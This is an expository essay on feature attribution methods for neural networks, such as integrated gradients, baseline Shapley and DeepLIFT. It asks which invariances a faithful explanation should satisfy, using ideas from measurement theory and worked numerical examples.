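# Which Invariances Should a Faithful Explanation of a Neural Network Satisfy?

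## What attribution methods compute

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a neural network by giving each feature of the input a number that represents how much it contributed to the output. A feature is one entry of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's blood pressure. The list of these numbers is called the attribution. Developers use attributions to debug models and to find out which patterns they have learned. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied an attribution method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists could consult the attributions in borderline cases.

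An attribution method can rank features differently for two networks that make the same predictions on every input. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a pair from the image classifier VGG19 by adding one small connection to a copy of the network, which did not change its final outputs. They then ran Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse heatmap of the image regions that count towards a class. For a photograph containing a soccer ball, the original network's heatmap highlighted the area around the ball, while the altered network's highlighted the upper left corner. When they ran Grad-CAM for the class "maze" instead, the original network's heatmap moved to the lines drawn on the grass, while the altered network's stayed in the corner. The altered network's heatmap highlighted the same corner for a photograph of a dog.

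This is a defect if the heatmap should describe how the predictions depend on the image, because the two heatmaps cannot then both be right. If it should instead describe the inner workings of the file, they may both be right, since the second file contains an extra connection.

### Networks, logits and gradients

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network's file contains little more than the weights and a description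 of the layout.

A classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_n}}$$

The gradient measures how sensitive an output is to the input. Let $f(x)$ be the output being explained, either a logit or a probability, and let $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ be the input. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates, which can all be computed in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation with respect to the weights, so it matters which gradient an explanation uses.

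The softmax formula also accounts for the two VGG19 files. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^t$, which cancels. This holds even if $t$ depends on the image, as long as it is the same for every class. Lerma and Lucas set $t$ to ten times the summed activations at the top left position of the network's last pooling layer, which condenses the image into a small grid. Every logit then depended heavily on that corner, but the probabilities did not change. Grad-CAM gave the same heatmap for both files when they computed it from the probabilities, and went wrong only when they computed it from the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already pointed out more generally that adding one arbitrary function to all logits changes their gradients arbitrarily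 without changing the training error. They concluded that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

### From the gradient to baseline Shapley

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself:

$$\text{Gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the class score to make saliency maps, pictures in which a pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot. The method remains standard teaching material, though *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

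Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

$$\text{GradientTimesInput}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly look at the product of each coefficient and its feature value to see where a linear model's prediction came from. In a deep network, the gradient replaces the coefficient.

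Both formulas use the slope at only one point, so they fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both formulas give the feature an attribution of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

The baseline, usually written $x'$, is the input with which an attribution compares the actual input. People judge whether something caused an outcome by imagining it absent, and the baseline is meant to represent that absence. A common choice is an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline for DNA sequences.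 They advise choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros.

Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

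Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

IG satisfies completeness, which means its attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

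$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

They recommend it when the output matters as an amount, such as an insurance premium that a model computes from someone's credit history. Every unit of the difference is then attributed to some feature.

Baseline Shapley gets to the same total by another route. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a shared cost among the people who cause it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define it as follows. Start with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes at each switch. Do this for all possible orders, and give each feature its average change. If $v(S)$ is the output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, then

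$$\text{BShap}_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(P_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi) \,\big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $P_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order. Completeness holds because the changes within any one order already add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method needs no gradients, so it also works for models that have none, such as decision trees. It is expensive, though. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, and nobody can go through all the orders of 10,000 things.

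IG and baseline Shapley can disagree on the same function and baseline. For example, they differ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so IG gives it all the credit, (1, 0). Baseline Shapley switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, so each feature gets half the credit, (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

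Two further methods work through the network's layers instead of treating $f$ as a whole. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the output value as the "relevance" of the output unit and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units in the layer below, typically in proportion to what they fed into it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the input features add up to the output.

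DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) first runs the baseline through the network and records every unit's activation. It then works backwards like LRP, but divides up the difference between the actual and baseline activations, so the feature scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

LRP and DeepLIFT work through a network layer by layer, so the arrangement of the layers can affect the result. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case that arises without tampering. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which after training only scale and shift activations by fixed amounts. An engineer can merge such a layer into its neighbour by changing the neighbour's weights and bias. The merge leaves the network's function the same but may change the relevances that LRP gives.

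### A model with two features

A small model shows the formulas side by side. Let the output be

$$f(C, H) = 0.5\,C + H$$

where $C$ is a temperature in degrees Celsius and $H$ is some second feature. The input is $C = 2$, $H = 4$, so the output is 5. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

The gradient is (0.5, 1) at every input. Gradient times input is (2 × 0.5, 4 × 1), or (1, 4). For IG, the gradient is constant along the line, so its average is also (0.5, 1), and multiplying by the distances from the baseline gives (1, 4). Baseline Shapley averages what each feature adds over the two orders in which $C$ and $H$ can be switched. Switching $C$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching $H$ then raises it to 5. Switching $H$ first raises the output from 0 to 4, and switching $C$ then raises it to 5. $C$ adds 1 and $H$ adds 4 in both orders, so the average is also (1, 4).

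| Method | C | H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The methods agree because, in a linear model, a feature's effect does not depend on the values of the other features, so neither the path nor the order matters. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that gradient times input, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline.

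The gradient measures the effect of one more degree, or of one more unit of $H$, and by that measure $H$ matters twice as much as $C$. The other three methods divide up the 5 points that separate this input from the baseline, and they give $H$ four times the share of $C$. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global. Both are correct, but a reader who does not know which kind they are looking at can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

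### Faithfulness, invariance and equivariance

A faithful explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

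User studies therefore cannot settle whether an attribution is faithful. One alternative is to change something that should make no difference to a true explanation and see how the attribution changes, if at all. This requires deciding what counts as "no difference". An output is invariant under a transformation of the input if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes in a corresponding way. For a transformation $T$ and an explanation $e(x)$ of the prediction at $x$, invariance means $e(Tx) = e(x)$, and equivariance, in its simplest form, means $e(Tx) = T e(x)$.

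Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, illustrate the difference between invariance and equivariance with a picture of a cat. If the cat moves one pixel to the right, the probability that the picture contains a cat should not change, but an outline of the cat should also move one pixel to the right. The same distinction applies to explanations. Suppose a model detects an abnormal heartbeat in a recording, and still detects it after we shift the whole recording in time. A heatmap over the recording should shift with it, while a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should stay the same. A heatmap that did not move would be wrong, so a changed attribution does not by itself indicate a problem.

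### Four kinds of change and five views

Four kinds of change are in dispute. A change of input encoding represents the same inputs with different numbers and adjusts the model so that its predictions stay the same. A change of output scale alters the score being explained, as when Lerma and Lucas shifted all the logits, or when an analyst explains a probability instead of a logit. A change of baseline keeps the model and the input but compares the input with a different reference. A change of weights changes the network's internals but not its output for any input. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, applied such a change to transformers, the networks behind language models, and got identical predictions but a different gradient ranking of their internal parts.

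Researchers disagree about which of these changes an explanation should ignore. One view is that only the input–output function should matter, so two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must get equal attributions. A second is that shifting the numbers that encode the input, changing their units or flipping their signs should not affect how much credit a feature gets. A third treats the baseline as part of the question. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat two attributions with different baselines as valid answers to different comparisons. A fourth is that an explanation should describe the mechanism, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways may deserve different explanations, unless they differ only by a symmetry, such as a rescaling that cancels out inside the network. A fifth is that the choice should depend on the task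 or the user, since a doctor reading a heartbeat and an engineer shrinking a network may need different invariances.

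## When a statement made with numbers is meaningful

The question of which changes an explanation should ignore is a case of an older question about measurement. The same temperature, hardness or test score can be expressed with different numbers, so scientists had to work out which conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. The most influential answer is the representational theory of measurement. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, trace it to a dispute about psychology. By the 1940s a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded that psychologists had no adequate basis for measurement, and psychologists with mathematical training responded by working out what measurement requires.

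### From objects to numbers

The theory starts with things and the relations between them, before introducing any numbers. For example, we can lay two straight rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one. A set of rods, together with this comparison and this way of joining them, forms an empirical structure.

The next step is a mapping $\phi$ that gives each rod a positive number. Relations between the numbers have to match relations between the rods. If $a \circ b$ stands for rods $a$ and $b$ laid end to end, then

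$$\phi(a) \geq \phi(b) \ \text{ exactly when } a \text{ is at least as long as } b, \qquad \phi(a \circ b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b)$$

Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. It preserves the relations, but it may give the same number to two rods of equal length. In measurement theory, a scale is a mapping of this kind.

Such a mapping may not exist. A representation theorem lists conditions on the rods under which it does. An experimenter can test some of them, such as that joining two rods in either order gives the same length, and that adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison does not change which side is longer. Others are harder to test directly. Enough copies of a short rod must match any long one, and if one rod is longer than another, some third rod must be short enough to fit into the gap. Luce and Suppes call this last condition solvability. If these conditions hold,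 one can construct $\phi$ by counting how many copies of a small rod match each of the others, which is how the centimetre marks on a ruler work.

A uniqueness theorem then shows how much choice is left. If $\phi$ meets both requirements, so does $\alpha\phi$ for any positive number $\alpha$, because multiplying every length by $\alpha$ preserves their order and the sums still hold. The mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that no other change works. For example, squaring each length fails because rods of 2 and 3 units make a rod of 5 units, but 4 and 9 do not add up to 25. The changes that still meet both requirements are called admissible transformations. For length, they are changes of unit, such as from metres to feet.

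### Four types of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by their admissible transformations in 1946. His types follow from how much structure the objects have.

If numbers only label classes, such as countries of birth, any numbering works as long as different classes get different numbers. This is a nominal scale, and every one-to-one renumbering is admissible.

If the objects also have an order, the numbers must respect it. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a person who ranks a list of items by preference. One can give the first item any number, then give each further item a number above, below or between the earlier ones to match its rank. Applying any strictly increasing function to these numbers gives an equally good numbering, so the scale is ordinal.

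Sometimes the gaps between objects are comparable too. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. On such an interval scale the admissible transformations are $\phi' = \alpha\phi + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$, a change of unit together with a shift of the zero point. Fahrenheit degrees come from Celsius degrees with $\alpha = 9/5$ and $\beta = 32$. Ratios of gaps survive this, because $\beta$ cancels in each subtraction and $\alpha$ cancels in the division:

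$$\frac{\phi'(a) - \phi'(b)}{\phi'(c) - \phi'(d)} = \frac{\alpha\,[\phi(a) - \phi(b)]}{\alpha\,[\phi(c) - \phi(d)]} = \frac{\phi(a) - \phi(b)}{\phi(c) - \phi(d)}$$

The transformation $\phi' = \alpha\phi + \beta$ does not preserve ratios of the values themselves unless $\beta = 0$. When the zero point is also fixed, as it is for length or mass, only the unit can change, by $\phi' = \alpha\phi$, and the scale is a ratio scale. Counting fixes both the unit and the zero point, and measurement theorists call it an absolute scale.

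Each type permits only some statements. Most of the examples in the table come from *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021).

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Keeps its truth value | Can change its truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one renumbering | "Most of these people come from Spain" | "The people with the lowest country codes come from Spain" |
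| Ordinal | Any increasing function | "The median wine of winery X is sweeter than that of winery Y" | "The average sweetness grade of X is higher than that of Y" |
| Interval | $\alpha\phi + \beta$, $\alpha > 0$ | "Rome and Oslo are twice as far apart in temperature as last month" | "20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C" |
| Ratio | $\alpha\phi$, $\alpha > 0$ | "Oslo is five times as far from Rome as Padua is" | "The distance from Rome to Oslo is more than 1,500" |

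Renumbering ordered labels can change which of two groups has the higher average, even when the labels stay in the same order. Sparkling wines, for example, carry labels that run from very dry to sweet. Ferrante and colleagues number each label by its maximum sugar content, and five bottles from winery X then average 14.6, against 14.2 for winery Y. Squaring the numbers keeps the labels in the same order, but X now averages 305.8 and Y averages 534.2, while the order of the medians does not change.

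It isn't meaningful to say that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The Kelvin scale starts at a true zero, the absence of thermal motion, so ratios are meaningful there. The two temperatures are about 293 K and 283 K, so the warmer one is about 4% warmer.

You can't tell a scale's type from its numbers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts the physicist Ernst Mach's 1896 argument that equal temperature steps have no definite meaning until people agree on a standard thermometer fluid. Different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. Realists about measurement disagree and hold that thermometers estimate a property that exists independently of how it is measured, which would explain why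 different methods tend to agree. On either view, we have to settle what the numbers represent before we can list the admissible transformations.

### Meaningful, meaningless and false

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, used scale types to test whether statements are meaningful. A statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under all the appropriate transformations of those quantities. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" meets this condition, but "The mass of the sun is greater than 1,000,000" does not, because its truth depends on the unit and no experiment could settle it until someone names one.

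The failure is sometimes harder to see. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose test scores only rank people. The psychologist proposes that a person with a lower ratio of score to age than another also has a lower IQ. Suppose a seven-year-old scores 3, a twelve-year-old scores 7, and the younger child has the higher IQ. The ratios are 3/7 and 7/12, so the younger child has the lower ratio and the hypothesis is false. If the score of 3 is renumbered as 6, the scores keep their order, but the ratios become 6/7 and 7/12, and the same two children fit the hypothesis.

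A false statement can still be meaningful. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. "20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C" is meaningless because it holds for the Celsius numbers but fails for the Fahrenheit ones. The test applies to conclusions, not to calculations. We can average the wine grades, but the comparison of the two wineries does not follow from the averages.

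Suppes considered making "meaningless" a third truth value next to true and false. But "this stone has mass 1" and its negation are both meaningless, while "this stone has mass 1 or it does not" is true in every unit and so counts as meaningful. He proposed that a compound statement is meaningful only if each of its elementary parts is. He then had to restrict the rules of inference, because ordinary logic can lead from meaningful premises to meaningless conclusions. For instance, "any number greater than 2 is greater than 1" implies "if this stone's mass is greater than 2, it is greater than 1", and the truth of each half of the second sentence depends on the unit.

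### Objections to the test

Critics want an argument for the standard theories' assumption that whatever is invariant under the admissible transformations is meaningful. One possible defence is that people assign numbers to rods so that they can use arithmetic to draw conclusions about the rods, and a result that depends on the choice of unit is not a conclusion about the rods. This is a good reason to reject statements that vary, but a weaker reason to accept every invariant statement, because a statement can stay the same under every change of unit and still be uninformative. Rizza also notes that invariance under scale transformations is only one of several ways to define the empirical content of a code, and that measurement theorists sometimes use codes that are neither numbers nor homomorphisms.

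Luce extended the idea of meaningfulness from statements to relations between objects. He tested a relation with automorphisms, which are one-to-one mappings of the whole structure onto itself that preserve its basic relations. Roberts (1980), in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that the test must also include endomorphisms, which preserve the basic relations but may map two objects to the same one. Suppose two stones balance on a pair of scales. Swapping them is an automorphism, and "these are two different stones" remains true. Mapping both to the first stone is an endomorphism, and it makes the statement false. Roberts's stricter test seems right here, since weighing cannot distinguish the two stones. The two tests agree for changes of unit and zero point, which never merge two values.

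The objection that matters most for attributions is that the test prohibits very little. Any unambiguous statement that fails it has an equivalent that passes. One only has to write out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C" becomes

$$T_1 - T_0 = 2\,(T_2 - T_0)$$

where $T_0$ is the number that the scale gives to the freezing point of water. In Celsius this is 20 − 0 = 2 × (10 − 0), and in Fahrenheit it is 68 − 32 = 2 × (50 − 32). The new statement holds on both scales, because the freezing point moves along with the temperatures. In the same way, one can repair the claim about the sun's mass by writing "1,000,000 times the mass of this lump of metal".

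On this view, the test is useful only for checking whether a statement follows from a given list of laws. If it does, the constants in those laws must be enough to make it invariant. Physicists use this in dimensional analysis, where a formula that needs an extra constant to balance its units cannot follow from laws that lack that constant.

Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, defend the test as a much stronger tool. They derive exact laws, including the Pythagorean theorem, from meaningfulness and fairly weak further conditions. The two positions are compatible, because invariance restricts a theory a great deal once its permitted constants are fixed, while for a single statement it mainly requires people to say what they are comparing with what.

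### The dispute over search engines

Researchers who study how to evaluate search engines have already argued over this doctrine. An evaluator marks each result on a page as relevant or not, and a formula turns these marks into a score. One popular formula, reciprocal rank, gives a page $1/d$ if the first relevant result is in position $d$, and 0 if no result is relevant. Researchers then average each engine's scores over many searches to decide which engine is better.

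Ferrante and colleagues argued that most popular scores of this kind are not interval scales, so comparisons of their averages are not meaningful. They proposed replacing each score with its position in the list of all possible scores. For pages of three results, the possible reciprocal ranks 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Reanalysing existing evaluations this way changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

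For example, engine A puts the first relevant result in second place in each of three searches, while engine B puts it first once and third twice. The average reciprocal rank is 0.50 for A and 0.56 for B. After the replacement, A averages 0.67 and B still averages 0.56. The possible scores are in the same order in both versions, so if only this order is meaningful, the averages don't show which engine is better.

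Moffat (2022) replied in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that a mapping into numbers is sound if there is an external reason for each number. Professors' ranks are only ordinal, but a university pays junior, assistant, associate and full professors $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, and nobody objects when its provost computes the average salary. Moffat also imagines a company whose surveys show that users value a results page at 1 cent if the first result is relevant, half a cent if the second is the first relevant one, and so on, so that reciprocal rank would measure what a page is worth to those users.

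In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr defended their position by pointing out that Moffat used "meaningful" in its everyday sense of "sensible", while in the theory it refers to invariance. They also insisted that the possible values of an interval scale must be equally spaced, because the solvability condition requires it, and so they denied that the professors' salaries can be averaged. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) reached a similar result. It defines the gap between two result pages as the number of pages ranked between them, and proves that under this definition only scores with equally spaced values are interval scales.

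The disagreement affected peer review. Moffat (2023) reports in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* that in November 2022 the chairs of a conference in the field asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averages of reciprocal rank. He answered with a quiz about eight numbers whose average is 812.50. Readers learn more about the numbers at each stage, until they know that these are the salaries of eight professors and that no other salary levels exist. Moffat thinks the average is legitimate at every stage, but Ferro told him that it is not appropriate at the final one.

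Equal spacing is useful because knowing which gaps between grades are larger, smaller or equal is then enough to fix the numbers, up to a choice of unit and zero point. Without equal spacing, that knowledge may not be enough. For example, the four grades of professor could be numbered 700, 750, 850 and 1,000, or 700, 760, 850 and 1,000, and all the gaps would compare in the same way. A group of five junior and three associate professors averages 756.25 with either set. Eight assistant professors average less than that with the first set (750) but more with the second (760).

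However, we know more than this about salaries. Dollars add up the same way whoever receives them, so the only admissible change is a change of currency, which doesn't affect how two average salaries compare. Moffat is therefore right about the professors. Luce and Suppes also note that, for quantities like length, a different formulation of the axioms makes solvability unnecessary.

Reciprocal rank is a harder case, because Moffat's user survey is imaginary. Without evidence that a relevant result in first place is worth twice as much as one in second place, other scores that preserve the order are equally good, and using them can change which engine wins, as it did with engines A and B. Moffat accepts that conclusions depend on the chosen mapping, and asks researchers to justify it in advance. He also cites a parable by the psychologist Frederic Lord, in which a statistician averages the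 numbers on football shirts because numbers "don't remember where they came from". Ferrante and colleagues counter with a later analysis of the parable, which argues that the averages are informative only because they reveal whether someone tampered with the machine that issued the numbers, so they tell us about the machine rather than the players. Both sides therefore have to say what the numbers represent before they can defend an average.

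### Testing sentences about attributions

Attributions raise the same problem. Sundararajan and Najmi come close to measurement theory with an axiom they call affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when one changes the unit and zero point of a feature and adjusts the function to match, so a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes basing the evaluation of AI systems on representational theory, starting from relations such as "is at least as capable as". Applying Suppes's test to whole sentences about an attribution goes further, but it relies on an analogy with masses and temperatures, and no representation theorem supports it.

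In this analogy, the objects are the states of the world that the inputs describe, and the structure includes the model's output for each state. A re-encoding is admissible if it gives the states new numbers without losing anything the old numbers represented, and each state keeps its output. We can therefore change the unit and zero point of a temperature, only the unit of a weight, and nothing about a count. For a feature that only ranks things, any increasing function is admissible. Sprumont's ordinality axiom, from the theory of cost sharing, requires invariance under all such functions.

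The test case is the model $f(C, H) = 0.5\,C + H$ from the previous section, with $C = 2$ °C, $H = 4$ and a baseline of 0 for both. In the last column of the table, the baseline is transported, meaning it is re-encoded together with the input, so 0 °C becomes 32 °F.

| Sentence | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients or baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$H$ matters more than $C$" | Fails: in units of ten degrees, $C$ gets 5 and $H$ gets 1 | Fails: in Fahrenheit, $C$ gets 9.9 and $H$ gets 4 | Passes |
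| "$C$ raised the score" | Passes, if it means that warmer inputs score higher | Fails: counted from 10 °C, $C$ is −8 and gets −4 | Passes |
| "$C$ contributed 1 point" | Fails: in Fahrenheit, $C$ gets 0.28 | Fails: in Fahrenheit, $C$ gets 9.9 | Passes |

Integrated gradients pass because a change of unit that doubles the distance between baseline and input also halves the slope, and a shift of the zero point moves the baseline and the input equally. The gradient does badly in the table, but a statement about it can be meaningful if it includes the necessary constants, such as the unit. For example, "One more degree Celsius raises the output by 0.5" is true however the file stores the temperature. For the other methods, the constant to include is the baseline, as in "$C$ contributed 1 point compared with 0 °C."

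The output has a scale type too. If a model computes an insurance premium, switching the premium from dollars to euros multiplies all the attributions by the same factor. "Age contributed 3" is then not meaningful, but "age contributed more than income" and "age raised the premium" still are.

A risk score that only ranks patients supports far fewer meaningful statements. Suppose the score is 0 at the baseline, 2 with only feature A switched to its actual value, 5 with only B switched, and 4 with both. A adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so baseline Shapley gives it +½. If we renumber the score of 5 as 8, the ranking of patients stays the same, but A now subtracts 4 when it comes second, so its attribution becomes −1. The statement "A raised the score" has changed from true to false. Converting a logit to a probability can have the same effect, because it also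 stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

These examples show why an attribution needs more than a list of numbers. Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes the output being explained, the choice of features (pixels, words or groups of them) and the rule for treating a feature as absent. They consider such items usually necessary to specify an attribution mathematically. The written-out constants in measurement theory serve the same purpose.

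A poor attribution method can pass the test. For example, a method could divide the difference between the output and the baseline output equally among all features, whatever the model does with them. Its attributions would stay the same under every re-encoding of the inputs with a transported baseline, but they would be useless for distinguishing features. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley also pass, yet they give different attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Measurement theorists avoid this problem for length by starting with an observable comparison of rods and then proving that the numbers match it. For attributions, there is no agreed way to compare contributions independently of the formulas.

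The same scheme covers changes to the weights. If we take an attribution to represent only the function from inputs to outputs, every change of weights that leaves all outputs the same is admissible, and a statement is meaningless if such a change alters its truth value. If we take the attribution to represent the mechanism, many of these changes are not admissible.

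## The view that only the input–output function should matter

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should not depend on a network's internals. To attribute an output, they argue, is to assign blame or credit for it to the input features, and this definition does not involve layers or weights. They also note that a network often has more weights than it needs to represent its function, so two different sets of weights can give the same function, and training may end at either set depending on the random initialization. For example, if both sets give every possible patient the same prediction, it would be odd for a patient's blood pressure to get more credit under one than under the other.

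Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model or an artefact of altering the data. A common test, for example, randomly changes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops. But the altered image may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

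### The axioms

$A_i(f)$ denotes the attribution of feature $i$ for function $f$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$. The argument uses six axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one feature and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, that feature gets a non-zero attribution |
| Dummy | If $f$ does not depend on feature $i$, then $A_i(f) = 0$ |
| Linearity | $A_i(af + bg) = a\,A_i(f) + b\,A_i(g)$ |
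| Completeness | $\sum_i A_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(f) = A_j(f)$ |

Linearity implies, for example, that if a model averages the outputs of two smaller models, its attributions are the averages of the two models' attributions. The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a) at inputs where the function is flat.

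Unlike the other five, implementation invariance excludes only methods that use the network's internals. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, note that it is pointless as a condition on functions, since a method that receives only $f$ has no access to the implementation and satisfies the axiom automatically.

### Why gradients pass and LRP and DeepLIFT fail

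Programs compute gradients by working through a network's layers, so one might expect the layers to affect the result. The chain rule prevents this. If the output $f$ depends on an intermediate quantity $h$, and $h$ depends on an input $x$, then

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{df}{dh} \cdot \frac{dh}{dx}$$

The program computes the right side, which equals the left side. The left side contains only the input and the output, so the product is the same whatever $h$ the engineer puts in between. Integrated gradients add up gradients, so they also depend only on the function.

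DeepLIFT and LRP replace the slopes with ratios of finite changes. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general. It holds when each step in a chain has a single input, because the change in $h$ cancels. It fails once a unit combines several inputs, because the unit's ratio then depends on how much all of them changed.

Their counterexample has this form. It consists of two small networks:

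$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If $x_1$ is less than 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. They therefore agree on every input.

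Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In $f$, the expression inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT multiplies each change inside by one half. $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ rises by 3 and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ by 1, which gives attributions of 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the inner expression rises from 0 to 1, as the output does, so the multiplier is 1. $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises by 2 and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ by 1, which gives attributions of 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

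IG integrates the gradient along the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Both networks output 0 until $\alpha = ½$, and after that the gradient is (1, −1). Since the gradient is nonzero on only half of the path, $x_1$ gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −1 × ½ = −0.5 in both networks.

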